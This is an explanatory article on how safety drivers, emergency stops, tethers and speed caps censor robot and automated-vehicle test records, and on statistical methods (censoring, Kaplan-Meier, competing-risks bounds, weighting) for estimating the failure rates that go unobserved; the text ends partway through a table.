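# How safety drivers, emergency stops and speed limits censor measured robot failures

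## What a safety intervention removes from a test record

Companies and laboratories test robots and automated vehicles with protections in place. A person sits ready to take the controls, a button halts the motion, a fence keeps people out of reach, a tether holds the machine up, or software limits its speed and force. A safety intervention is any such act or device that stops or alters a robot's behaviour during a test to prevent harm. Safety interventions end many failures before anyone can see how bad they would have been, so records of supervised testing tend to understate how often the machine would fail on its own and how much damage it would do.

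The Drive's *‘Full Self-Driving’ Tesla Nearly Hits Biker Seconds After YouTuber Trumpets Beta Safety* describes a February 2022 incident, caught on video, in which two Tesla enthusiasts ride through San Francisco with the car's beta software driving. The passenger is praising the safety benefits of software updates when the car veers toward a cyclist. The driver grabs the wheel, and the car misses. He immediately says, "It wouldn't have hit him!" He may have been right, but nobody can check, because he took over the steering before the software could either hit or avoid the cyclist.

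This was a customer's car, so no test log existed. If a company had been testing it under a California permit, the event would have filled one row of the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the form California's Department of Motor Vehicles used until it changed its rules in 2026. The form had columns for the date, the vehicle, the party that switched the system off, the type of road and the facts that caused the event, but none for what would have happened if no one had taken control. The row would have shown a takeover by the person watching the car and no collision.

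That person is called the safety operator, or in a car, the safety driver. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's current testing rules, requires the safety driver to monitor the road, supervise the vehicle and be able to take over immediately. The rules define an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. Tesla's beta software did not meet that definition because it relied on the driver's constant attention.

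A disengagement is the switching off of automated driving, by either the operator or the system. In the cars that Uber tested in Arizona, the operator could disengage the system by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob. The system could also disengage itself, with an early warning when the car was about to leave the mapped area, or suddenly after a sensor error. In the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined the term more narrowly, covering only deactivations that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safety required.

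### From fault to injury

A robot failure that hurts someone starts with a fault in the hardware, software or design. The fault leads to hazardous behaviour, which leads to contact and then injury. Severity is the amount of harm that results, which is separate from how often faults occur.

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a software fault led to hazardous driving and then to a death, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the event almost second by second. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. The fault was that the software discarded her tracking history whenever the classification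 changed, and with it the evidence that she was crossing. The hazardous behaviour was that the car continued at about 44 mph along a path that its software treated as clear.

The software did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. This triggered a one-second delay in emergency braking, which Uber had programmed because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator, who had been looking down toward her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

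The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If the operator had braked three seconds before impact, the car would have had the same fault and been heading for the same pedestrian, but the log would have shown only a takeover on a dark road. It would also have ended before the one-second delay in braking began. An early takeover can therefore keep both a collision and any faults that would have appeared later out of the record.

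### What goes missing, and which protections remove it

A safety intervention can remove a failure from the test record entirely, remove only its outcome, or make the recorded outcome milder than the robot alone would have produced. Safety drivers, emergency stops and speed limits act at different points in the sequence of events, so they differ in which of these effects they mostly cause.

| Protection | Where it cuts the chain | Main loss |
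|---|---|---|
| Takeover in response to danger | Between hazardous behaviour and contact | Outcome missing; severity reduced if contact still occurs |
| Takeover planned in advance | Before the hazardous behaviour | Failure never recorded |
| Emergency stop | Between hazardous behaviour and contact | Outcome missing |
| Cage or barrier | Between hazardous behaviour and contact with a person | Failure often never recorded, since a swing through empty space can pass for ordinary motion |
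| Tether | Between loss of balance and the fall | Outcome missing |
| Speed cap | Between contact and injury; sometimes before contact, by leaving more time to react | Severity reduced |
| Force cap | Between contact and injury | Severity reduced |

Uber's brief trial in San Francisco in December 2016 shows how a safety intervention can keep a failure out of the test record. A passenger on a demonstration ride wrote in KQED's *A Warning to People Who Bike* that the car made an unsafe "right hook", a right turn across a bike lane that can cut off a cyclist going straight on. Fortune's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists* (2016) reports that Uber told its test drivers to disengage the software before right turns on streets with bike lanes while engineers worked on the problem. This was a sensible stopgap, but a driver who followed the instruction gave the software no chance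 to make the bad turn, so the test log could grow by thousands of miles without recording a fault that Uber knew about.

Missing outcomes are the most common loss, and emergency stops cause them as readily as takeovers do. An emergency stop halts a machine at once and overrides its program. In one of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, a company employee rode in the passenger seat with access to a touchscreen button that, Teslarati reports, was labeled "Stop in Lane". When the car and a UPS truck both headed for the same parking space, the employee pressed the button and the car stopped. Torque News describes the two vehicles as on a collision course. Either might have yielded a moment later, but the stop made it impossible to find out.

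Stopping a walking robot is harder, since a humanoid that loses power tends to fall over. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics says that an early safety controller for its robot Digit sat outside the robot, and that the robot would fall if communication failed. The company later moved the controller on board and added a controlled stop before the power cut. This matters when counting falls, because a fall that follows a lost radio link is evidence about the safety equipment and only weak evidence about how well the robot walks.

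Laboratories often hang humanoids from a frame or crane for the same reason. Dynamic Business describes a video of a Unitree H1, a humanoid about 180 cm tall, thrashing while hanging from a crane until the crane came down. The video clearly shows hazardous behaviour, but it is poor evidence of what the same software would have done in ordinary use, because a hanging robot is not standing on a floor and cannot topple onto a bystander.

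When an intervention reduces the severity of a crash, its effect is easier to overlook because the record still contains an outcome. In February 2022, a cyclist in San Francisco rode through a stop sign in front of a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. According to a crash report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the car began to brake, the test driver disengaged the system and continued braking, and the car and cyclist collided. The report lists a speed of 4 mph and no injuries. The car was already slowing when the driver took over, so the driver may not have lowered the collision speed at all, but treating 4 mph as the software's own result assumes this.

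Caps on speed and force reduce the severity of failures by design. Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph, and a robot arm that shares a workspace with people may be limited in how hard it can push. An injury recorded as a bruise under such a cap might have been a fracture without it, though how harm scales with speed is a separate problem. The rules for humanoids are less settled. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that the existing international standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, focus on robot arms and collaborative robots, and it describes work without barriers as a goal not yet reached.

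Robot-learning experiments are also interrupted by resets, in which a person or device returns the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. If a robot knocks over a cup of water and a researcher sets it upright, the log may contain the failed grasp, but it will not contain what the robot would have done next on a wet table.

### Why testers accept the loss

A regulator or buyer wants to know the underlying failure rate, or how often the machine would fail per mile, hour or trial if nobody and nothing intervened. "Failure" can mean any event of interest. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the word for crashes or deaths and model the rate as a constant probability per mile, though they concede this approximation may not hold.

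When an operator takes over from a robot during a test, the record is censored, which is the statistical term for observation that ends before the event of interest could occur. A doctor who loses touch with a patient after three years knows only that the patient lived at least that long. Similarly, an engineer looking at a takeover knows only that the robot had not collided by then. The takeover is harder to interpret than the doctor's case because operators tend to step in just when a collision looks near.

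A fleet that drives a million miles might record 2 collisions and 100 takeovers. If no takeover caused either collision, and each takeover prevented at most one collision, the cars alone would have had between 2 and 102 collisions. Even 102 may be too low, because the count of takeovers may leave out planned disengagements, such as those Uber ordered before right turns.

Removing the protections would reduce uncertainty about how failures would have ended, but it would put people at risk. The log of the Uber crash in Tempe is complete because the operator did not intervene, and a woman died. The NTSB faulted Uber for deactivating the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Uber later made both available again during automated driving, which made testing safer but added another way to stop a failure before its outcome appeared.

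Waymo researchers Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) write in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that cautious disengagements lower the risk of collision during testing, so outcomes with an operator aboard may differ from outcomes without one. In the Phoenix area, Waymo drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020.

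Supervised testing also continues on a large scale. Holders of California testing permits, some of whom are allowed to test without a driver, covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Removing the safety drivers from such fleets just to get better statistics would be hard to defend, so the practical question is how to interpret the records of supervised tests.

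### Takeovers that hide no failure

Correcting the record by counting every takeover as a prevented crash overstates how many crashes would have happened without the driver, probably by a great deal.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed California's disengagement reports for the US Department of Transportation. Drivers initiated 7,279 of the 8,216 disengagements reported for 2022 and 5,495 of the 6,562 reported for 2023; the systems initiated the rest. Many of the driver-initiated disengagements were precautionary, because drivers were instructed to disengage if they had any doubt. The written explanations seldom show whether an intervention was precautionary or necessary, because companies reused the same phrases so often that distinct descriptions made up only 4 percent of the reports.

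California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies dropping the disengagement reports on the grounds that they include precautionary and routine interventions. Waymo's simulations support this reasoning. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened without each disengagement and found no contact in more than 99.9 percent of cases. That percentage is inflated because it includes disengagements unrelated to safety, and the remaining fraction of a percent still matters because real collisions are so rare.

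When the system initiates a disengagement and a safety driver takes the wheel, the record contains a detected problem but no evidence on whether the car could have dealt with it alone. With nobody aboard to take over, the car would have had to bring itself to a stable stop, and it might well have managed to.

Some interventions make the outcome worse. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View who took control after another car moved abruptly toward the vehicle, and was then in a collision that injured a motorcyclist while driving manually. In October 2023, according to a crash report to NHTSA (2023), a Waymo car in San Francisco had stopped for pedestrians and then for a cyclist on the sidewalk. The test driver took over before the cyclist reached the crossing and accelerated into the turn, and the car and the cyclist collided.

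Remote operators can also cause collisions. ArenaEV counts three collisions after remote interventions in Tesla vehicles. In one, in Austin in July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took control and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. California's rules distinguish this kind of remote driving from remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle advice or information but does not steer it. A collision count that ignores who had control would include this crash among the software's failures.

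## How to count a trial that an intervention cut short

Suppose a laboratory tests a robot arm in 200 trials of one task, where a full trial lasts one unit of time. The arm completes 150 trials on its own and fails in 10 without intervention. The safety operator intervenes in the other 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every failure and intervention happens exactly halfway through its trial.

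The arm's measured failure rate depends on how the analyst treats the 40 interrupted trials. Four conventions are common, and each gives a different rate from the same log.

| Treatment of the 40 interventions | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Count them as successes | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Drop them | 10 of 160 | 6.25% |
| Keep them as censored | 10 failures over 175 units of running time, assuming a constant rate | about 5.6% |

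Suppose that 16 of the 40 interrupted trials would have ended in failure if the operator had done nothing. A real laboratory would have no direct way to learn this number, but here it gives an underlying failure rate of 26 in 200 trials, or 13 percent. Counting interventions as failures gives almost twice that rate, and the other three conventions give less than half of it.

### What each convention measures

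Counting interventions as failures measures how often a trial fails to finish unaided. A warehouse that has to pay someone to attend to every stoppage would want this number, since a needless stop costs it as much as a necessary one. The convention also suits a cautious decision about removing the operator, because it counts every intervention against the arm. But its accuracy as an estimate of the underlying failure rate depends on the operator's judgement. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) makes the general point that analysts who treat censoring times as event times systematically underestimate survival times. A company that outsiders judge by its intervention rate can also lower the rate by telling its operators to wait longer, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reliance on disengagement rates rewards companies for improving the rate rather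 than safety.

Counting interventions as successes measures how often the arm fails with the operator on duty. "Success" here means only that no failure occurred, even if the arm did not finish the task. This figure suits a buyer who will keep an operator with similar skills, training and workload, but not one who plans to run the arm without an operator, because it counts every failure the operator prevented as a success.

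Dropping interrupted trials gives a failure rate for only the trials that the operator let run. This is harmless if the interruptions had nothing to do with the arm, such as a fire alarm or the end of a shift. It is hard to defend when the operator stepped in because something looked wrong, since dropping trials that were more likely to fail can make the measured failure rate too low.

Keeping the interrupted trials as censored means using the half of each trial that the laboratory observed and making no direct claim about the other half. Of the four conventions, this one is most clearly meant to estimate the underlying failure rate, and its result is correct if the interventions were unrelated to how the trials were going. It also uses more of the data than dropping the trials does. The 40 interrupted trials add 20 units of running time without a failure, which lowers the estimate from 6.25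 percent when they are dropped to 5.6 percent.

Drug trials raise the same choice. A patient in a trial of a pain treatment may take an additional painkiller that the protocol forbids, and the statistician must decide what to do with that patient's pain scores. The international council that harmonises the rules for such trials, ICH (2020), calls events of this kind intercurrent events. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* lists the five strategies in the council's guideline, and four of them match the robot conventions fairly well:

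- A "composite" strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for instance by assigning the patient the worst score. This corresponds to counting an intervention as a failure.
- A "treatment policy" strategy uses the scores as they are, extra painkiller included, much as an analyst counts a rescued trial as a success.
- A "principal stratum" strategy restricts the question to patients who would not have had the event. Dropping interrupted trials does this for one particular operator.
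- A "hypothetical" strategy asks what the score would have been without the event, which is what the censored estimate is for.

*Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* describes the remaining strategy, "while on treatment", as using "values of the variable up to the time of the intercurrent event". For the arm, that would give 10 failures in 175 units of running time, which would not cover what came after a takeover.

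*The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, accepts the treatment-policy strategy for evaluating an intervention in routine practice only if the event would also occur there. For robots, this means an analyst should count rescues as successes only if someone will be there to rescue the robot after it is sold. The primer also recommends choosing a strategy for each type of event rather than one for the whole study. For example, an analyst has no reason to treat a stop because the arm was swinging toward someone's head like a stop because the camera's battery died. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms that move objects between bins, follows this practice. It counts an operation that triggers a safety stop as one that never succeeds, and a run that reaches the time limit as censored.

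### Hazard and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

The censored estimate rests on the idea of a hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given moment among trials that have not failed yet. If T is the time at which the arm would fail, the hazard at time t is

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero.

The probability that the arm gets past time t without failing, usually written S(t), follows from the hazard:

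S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

If the hazard is constant, an analyst can estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the total running time. The 150 completed trials contribute 150 units, the 10 failed trials contribute 5, and the 40 interrupted trials contribute 20. Ten failures in 175 units give a hazard of 0.057 per unit, and the chance of failing within one full trial is 1 − exp(−0.057), or about 5.6 percent.

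A constant hazard is a strong assumption. Robots may fail more often at the start of a task, when they have to find the object, or near the end, when they have to put it down. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published an estimator in 1958 that lets the hazard vary freely. At each time tᵢ when at least one failure happens, the analyst counts the failures, dᵢ, and the trials still running just before, nᵢ. The estimate of S(t) is the product of the survival fractions up to time t:

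Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all tᵢ ≤ t.

An interrupted trial counts toward nᵢ until the intervention and then leaves the calculation. The failures and interventions in the example all happen at mid-trial, so there is only one fraction to compute, and it depends on which events are counted first. The usual rule counts failures first, so 200 trials are still running and the failure rate is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. If the interventions came first, only 160 trials would still be running, and the rate would be 6.25 percent. With half of the interventions before the failures and half after, it would be 10 in 180, or 5.6 percent. Letting the hazard vary over time therefore makes little difference here. The Kaplan–Meier estimate stays between the figure for counting interventions as successes and the figure for dropping them, well below 13 percent.

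Treating interrupted trials as censored is correct if the trials that the operator interrupted at a given time would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the trials that kept running. This is the independence assumption. Statisticians call censoring non-informative when it holds and informative when it does not. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* describes non-informative censoring as the case in which knowing when an observation was cut off provides no further information about what lay ahead. A takeover provides a great deal of such information, because operators usually step in when a failure seems about to happen.

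Informative censoring can also have less obvious sources, such as losing track of another vehicle. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier method to what happened after drivers switched off a driver-assistance system during a conflict with the car ahead. Of 2,031 such events, 1,021 ended with the conflict resolved. In 772 others the researchers lost track of the car ahead, in 34 the driver switched the assistance back on, and in 204 the five-second observation window ran out. The window doesn't bias the estimates, because it is the same length for every event. Losing the car ahead can bias them, because the car may have left the lane, which ends the danger, or the sensors may have dropped it while the danger was still growing, and the estimates treat both cases the same way. The researchers note that their uncertainty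 ranges cover sampling error but not bias from informative censoring. Ordinary confidence intervals around a robot's failure rate also leave out this bias, so a narrow interval can still miss the true rate.

### Why the censored estimate comes out low

With a hazard of 0.057 per unit, a trial has about a 2.8 percent chance of failing during its second half. Across the 40 interrupted trials, that gives 1.1 expected failures. The censored estimate therefore implies that the operator's 40 interventions prevented about one failure. That number is reasonable if the operator pressed the stop button at random, but implausibly low if the operator watched the arm and pressed the button when it headed for a glass.

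The lowest possible figure, 5 percent, would be right if the operator had prevented no failures. The censored estimate can't be much higher when unaided failures are rare, because the method estimates how the interrupted trials would have ended from those failures alone, and they are the ones the operator did not catch.

As a result, a better operator makes the same robot look safer. Suppose the operator had also stepped in just before 8 of the 10 unaided failures. The log would then contain 2 failures and 48 interventions over the same 175 units of running time, and the censored estimate would drop from 5.6 to 1.1 percent. The arm's software and its underlying failure rate of 13 percent would not have changed.

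Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, describes a result by Tim Bedford and Isaac Meilijson that generalizes this. Suppose failures and interventions occur at constant observed rates λ₁ and λ₂, and the underlying failure rate λ is also constant. Then λ can be anywhere from λ₁ up to, but not including, λ₁ + λ₂. Assuming independence sets λ equal to λ₁, the most optimistic value the data allow. For the arm, λ₁ is 0.057 and λ₂ is 0.229, so the underlying rate could be anything from 0.057 to just under 0.286 per unit, or between 5.6 and 24.9 percent per trial.

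### Identical logs from different robots

The wide range is not specific to this example, and collecting more trials of the same kind does not narrow it. The theory of competing risks explains why. It deals with cases where several causes could end an observation and only the earliest one does. Lindqvist traces the subject to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from other causes of death. In a robot test, the competing risks are failure, at time T, and intervention, at time C. The log records the shorter of the two times and which event ended the trial.

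*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) distinguishes "crude" probabilities, which describe what happens while all the risks are present, from "net" probabilities, which describe what would happen if only one risk existed. For the arm, the crude failure rate is the 5 percent of trials that failed with an operator standing by, and the net rate is the underlying failure rate, or how often it would fail if no one intervened.

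Tsiatis proved that the crude probabilities do not determine the net ones. For any log, some model in which failures and interventions are independent reproduces it exactly. Infinitely many models in which the two are dependent fit equally well but imply different underlying failure rates.

Suppose operators at two laboratories each interrupt 40 trials. The first operator is nervous, and all 40 would have succeeded, while the second is superb, and all 40 would have failed. The underlying failure rate is 5 percent at the first laboratory and 25 percent at the second, yet their logs could be identical. Running 200,000 trials at each laboratory in the same proportions would make the crude rates very precise but still wouldn't show which kind of operator each one had.

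An analyst cannot test the independence assumption by checking whether a model based on it fits the data, because Tsiatis proved that an independent model that fits always exists. He noted that researchers often made this check and were pleased with the agreement.

The estimate can also be too pessimistic. Tsiatis gives a simple, invented example with two linked causes of death. In one setting, the true chance of surviving the first cause up to time 10 is 37 percent, but the usual calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, gives 14 percent. Something similar could happen in robot testing if an operator kept stopping odd but harmless motions and missed dangerous ones that looked ordinary. Takeovers usually make the estimate too optimistic instead, but that is a judgement about operators that can't be made from the log.

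The log does set limits, however. Arthur Peterson derived them in 1976, and Lindqvist states them in a form that applies directly to robot trials:

P(T ≤ t and T < C) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(min(T, C) ≤ t).

The left side is the share of trials that visibly failed by time t, and the right side is the share that had failed or been stopped by then. The middle term, the share that would have failed by then with nobody intervening, lies between them. For a full trial of the arm, the limits are 5 and 25 percent, the same figures that come from counting every intervention as a success or as a failure, respectively. Peterson also showed that these limits are the tightest possible at any single time, so no analysis of the same log can narrow them without adding an assumption.

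### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity tables

The simplest correction is to report only the two limits, as in the range of 2 to 102 collisions for the million-mile fleet. This requires no assumption about how operators decide to intervene, but the log must be complete and correctly labelled. Unlogged planned takeovers make the upper limit too low, and the lower limit is too high if the analyst counts collisions caused by an intervention as unaided failures. A count of dangerous moments will also miss those that end harmlessly and that neither the machine nor the operator detects, a problem that Zhao and colleagues raise for disengagement data.

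The larger problem with worst-case bounds is that even modest censoring usually makes Peterson's limits too far apart to be useful, as Slud and Rubinstein (1983) observe in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*. They narrow the limits by using a ratio, ρ, which is the failure hazard of a subject who has been censored divided by that of a subject still under observation. Setting ρ to 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, while 0 and infinity give Peterson's two limits. An analyst who can defend a range for ρ can use it to calculate bounds on the failure rate.

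Slud and Rubinstein apply this to data on 167 men with prostate cancer, of whom 113 died of heart attacks and 54 of strokes or blood clots in the lung. They treat the heart attacks as the event of interest and the other deaths as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 31 percent of the men would have gone 51 months without a fatal heart attack. Peterson's limits are 17 and 43 percent. If ρ is between one half and two, the range narrows to 26 to 36 percent.

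A factor of two is far too small for takeovers, though it may be sensible for patients. Applied to the robot arm, with the constant hazard as a baseline, it would give a failure rate between 5.3 and 6.1 percent, which excludes the correct answer. For 16 of the 40 interrupted trials to fail in their second half, they would have to fail at about 18 times the rate of the others. Nobody used to medical data would think of trying a factor that large, but it only means that the operator was right to intervene two times in five.

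Robot tests are therefore easier to analyze with q, the share of interventions that would have ended in failure. The failure rate in the example is (10 + 40q) / 200, and a sensitivity table lists this rate for a range of q values.

| Interrupted trials that would have failed | Share of interventions | Failure rate | Hazard after intervention, relative to the constant-hazard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
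| 0 of 40 | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| about 1 of 40 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1 |
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 7% | 3.7 |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 10% | 10 |
| 16 of 40 | 40% | 13% | 18 |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 17% | 32 |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 25% | no upper limit |

Each additional prevented failure adds half a percentage point to the failure rate. A buyer who can accept a rate of 10 percent therefore only needs to determine whether the operator prevented more than 10 failures. Videos of the 40 interventions, or simulations of how those trials would have continued, can provide evidence on this. The table doesn't show which row is right, and without such evidence someone with a stake in the result can easily favor the upper rows.

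A single value of q also hides differences between interventions. A company that updates its software halfway through a test may have a q of 60 percent before the update and 10 percent after it. Applying the average to the new version would make it look worse than it is. If a new operator waits longer before intervening, a larger share of the interventions will be real rescues, and the average can make the robot look better than it is. A careful analyst would make separate tables for different software versions, operators and kinds of intervention where there is enough data. Severity also needs to be assessed separately, because a count of 16 prevented failures doesn't distinguish dropped spoons from broken wrists.

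### Weighting the trials that nobody interrupted

Another correction, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, uses similar trials that ran to the end to estimate the missing outcomes. The analyst estimates each trial's probability of running without intervention, given its conditions, and weights each completed trial by one divided by that probability. A completed trial that had a 50 percent chance of interruption counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar trial that the operator stopped.

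Suppose 100 of the arm's trials were on a clear table and 100 on a cluttered one. The clear table had 94 successes, 2 failures and 4 interventions, and the cluttered table had 56 successes, 8 failures and 36 interventions. The totals are the same as before. Each uninterrupted trial gets a weight of 1/0.96 on the clear table and 1/0.64 on the cluttered one. The weighted number of failures is 2/0.96 + 8/0.64, or 14.6, which makes the failure rate 7.3 percent.

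That estimate is better than the 6.25 percent from dropping the interrupted trials, because it corrects for the operator intervening more often on the harder table, but it is still far below 13 percent. The calculation assumes that, on a cluttered table, the trials the operator stopped were no more likely to fail than those left to run. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* states the general condition: the survival time and the censoring time must be independent given the context and the chosen action. For takeovers, this means the log must contain everything the operator reacted to. Clutter is easy to record, but it is much harder to record that the gripper had started to tremble, or that the operator had seen the same approach go wrong that morning.

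How much this matters depends on how closely interventions track failures. Slud and Rubinstein studied populations in which censoring and death were linked only because some groups had higher rates of both. Among many such cases, they found serious errors in the Kaplan–Meier estimate only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to risk. One of the bad cases had five equally large groups with death rates from 1 to 5, and each group's censoring rate was twice its death rate. The estimate was 48 percent when true survival was 40 percent, and 31 percent when it was 20 percent. So if operators stepped in more often on hard tasks but otherwise at random, the error might be tolerable, and weighting by task would correct it. But if operators can see individual failures coming, interventions track failures more closely, even within a task, and weighting by task doesn't correct for that.

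Weighting also requires every kind of trial to have some real chance of running to the end. If operators always intervene in a certain situation, there are no uninterrupted trials to represent the interrupted ones. The method becomes unstable well before that point, because a completed trial that had a 1 percent chance of escaping intervention counts as a hundred trials. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) sets a cutoff of 5 percent for the estimated probability of remaining under observation. In its data, that probability was 80 percent at week 18 and 6 percent at week 37, then fell to practically zero a week later, so the researchers interpreted the weighted results only up to week 37. A robot tester could adopt the same rule, which would at least identify the situations where the test can't support an estimate. Those will often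 be the most dangerous situations, because operators intervene most reliably in them.

### Borrowing from maintenance

In the older literature, the closest parallel to a takeover may be preventive maintenance. A crew replaces a part because it looks worn, so nobody learns when it would have broken. Lindqvist calls it clearly unreasonable to treat the replacement time and the failure time as independent, since the crew is likely to know something about the part's condition and act on it.

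Roger Cooke proposed a different assumption for such cases, called random signs censoring. It assumes that a part gives some warning before it fails, and that the crew notices the warning with a probability that does not depend on the part's age. The failure times observed when the crew misses the warning are then a representative sample of all failure times, so an analyst can recover the full distribution from them. For a robot that runs until it fails or someone stops it, the equivalent would be an operator who prevents, say, four out of five failures, no matter how long the robot has been running.

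Cooke's assumption is more realistic than independence, but precautionary takeovers break it. If an operator sometimes steps in unnecessarily, they have many more chances to do so in a run that would have lasted ten hours than in one that would have failed after ten minutes. Late failures are then cut off more often than early ones, and the failures that are recorded are no longer a representative sample. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, because a tired operator would miss more late failures and so more of them would be recorded. Lindqvist and two colleagues developed a version that models how a maintenance crew's alertness changes over time, but it is a special case of Cooke's assumption and has the same weakness.

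Recorded background variables can also help in principle. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which they overcome Tsiatis's negative result in two standard families of models. But the analyst has to accept the form of the model and have suitable variables, which public takeover data have mostly lacked.

### Models that treat the disengagement as the event

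Some reliability researchers avoid the missing outcome by counting the disengagements themselves. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) did this with 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, taken from California's reports for December 2017 to November 2019.

Disengagements are recurrent events, because a driver can switch the system back on and the same car can disengage many times. Hong and colleagues modelled them as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a rate that may change over time. For car i on day t, the rate is

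λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the distance driven that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements to expect per thousand miles. They fitted several standard curves from software reliability to λ₀(t), along with a flexible curve that could follow the data more closely.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
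| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

The fitted disengagement rate fell over the two years for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Hong and colleagues concluded that the reliability of automated vehicles was improving overall. Pony AI's rate fell most steeply, from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1, but all of its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

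Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same data with a simpler model based on each company's monthly totals. In this model, Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2 percent a month. However, its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would predict, and after allowing for the extra variation, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change. The declines for Cruise, at about 7 percent a month, and Pony AI, at about 14 percent, remained clear after this correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues advised continuing to monitor and not reporting progress. Monthly totals hide differences between vehicles, so this result does not prove that Waymo made no progress, but it shows that even the trend in disengagements was less certain than it appeared from the smooth curves.

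These models estimate the rate of disengagements per thousand miles with a driver on board. Hong and colleagues call this rate a proxy for reliability, and so does *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which uses it to plan how much testing a vehicle needs. However, drivers initiated most of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues counted for 2022 and 2023, many of them as a precaution. The proxy would be fairly natural if disengagements were as the 2023 paper describes them, events in which the vehicle detects a failure and tells the driver to take control.

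Pan and colleagues are more guarded, calling a disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" that misses hazardous behaviour when no takeover follows. They advise against pooling disengagements with collisions without an explicit model of severity. Zhao and colleagues go further and think it is wrong to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, though they accept that its trend is useful for planning tests. But a falling trend may reflect better software, more trusting drivers or both, and a trend over many software versions does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

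The two laboratories have identical logs, so fitting a model of this kind to either one would produce the same estimate of 0.23 interventions per unit of running time (40 in 175). That estimate would be sound in both cases, although one arm fails five times as often as the other when left alone.

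## Why operators take over at different moments

The two laboratories have identical logs only because one operator stops trials that would have succeeded and the other stops trials that would have failed. Real operators do some of both, in proportions that vary with the person, the employer's instructions and how the machine has behaved so far. A takeover rate therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot.

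### The operator as a detector

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, provides a simple model of takeovers. Whenever something odd happens, the operator takes over if the danger seems to exceed a certain level, called the takeover threshold. A takeover is a hit if the machine would have failed and a false alarm if it would have coped. Letting the machine continue when it would fail is a miss. Zhao and colleagues classify errors in disengagement data in much the same way. Their false positives include takeovers by drivers who doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, and takeovers that only prevent an uncomfortable ride.

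Suppose that in a million miles a fleet meets F situations in which the car would crash if left alone, and N situations that look alarming but would end harmlessly. If operators catch a share h of the first kind and take over needlessly in a share f of the second, the record will show

takeovers = F·h + N·f

crashes = F·(1 − h).

A lower threshold raises both h and f. To see by how much, let F be 10 and N be 1,000. Assume that perceived danger follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of situation, and that its average is three standard deviations higher when the car is about to crash.

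| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless scare | Failures caught | Needless takeovers | All takeovers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 309 | 318 | 0.06 |
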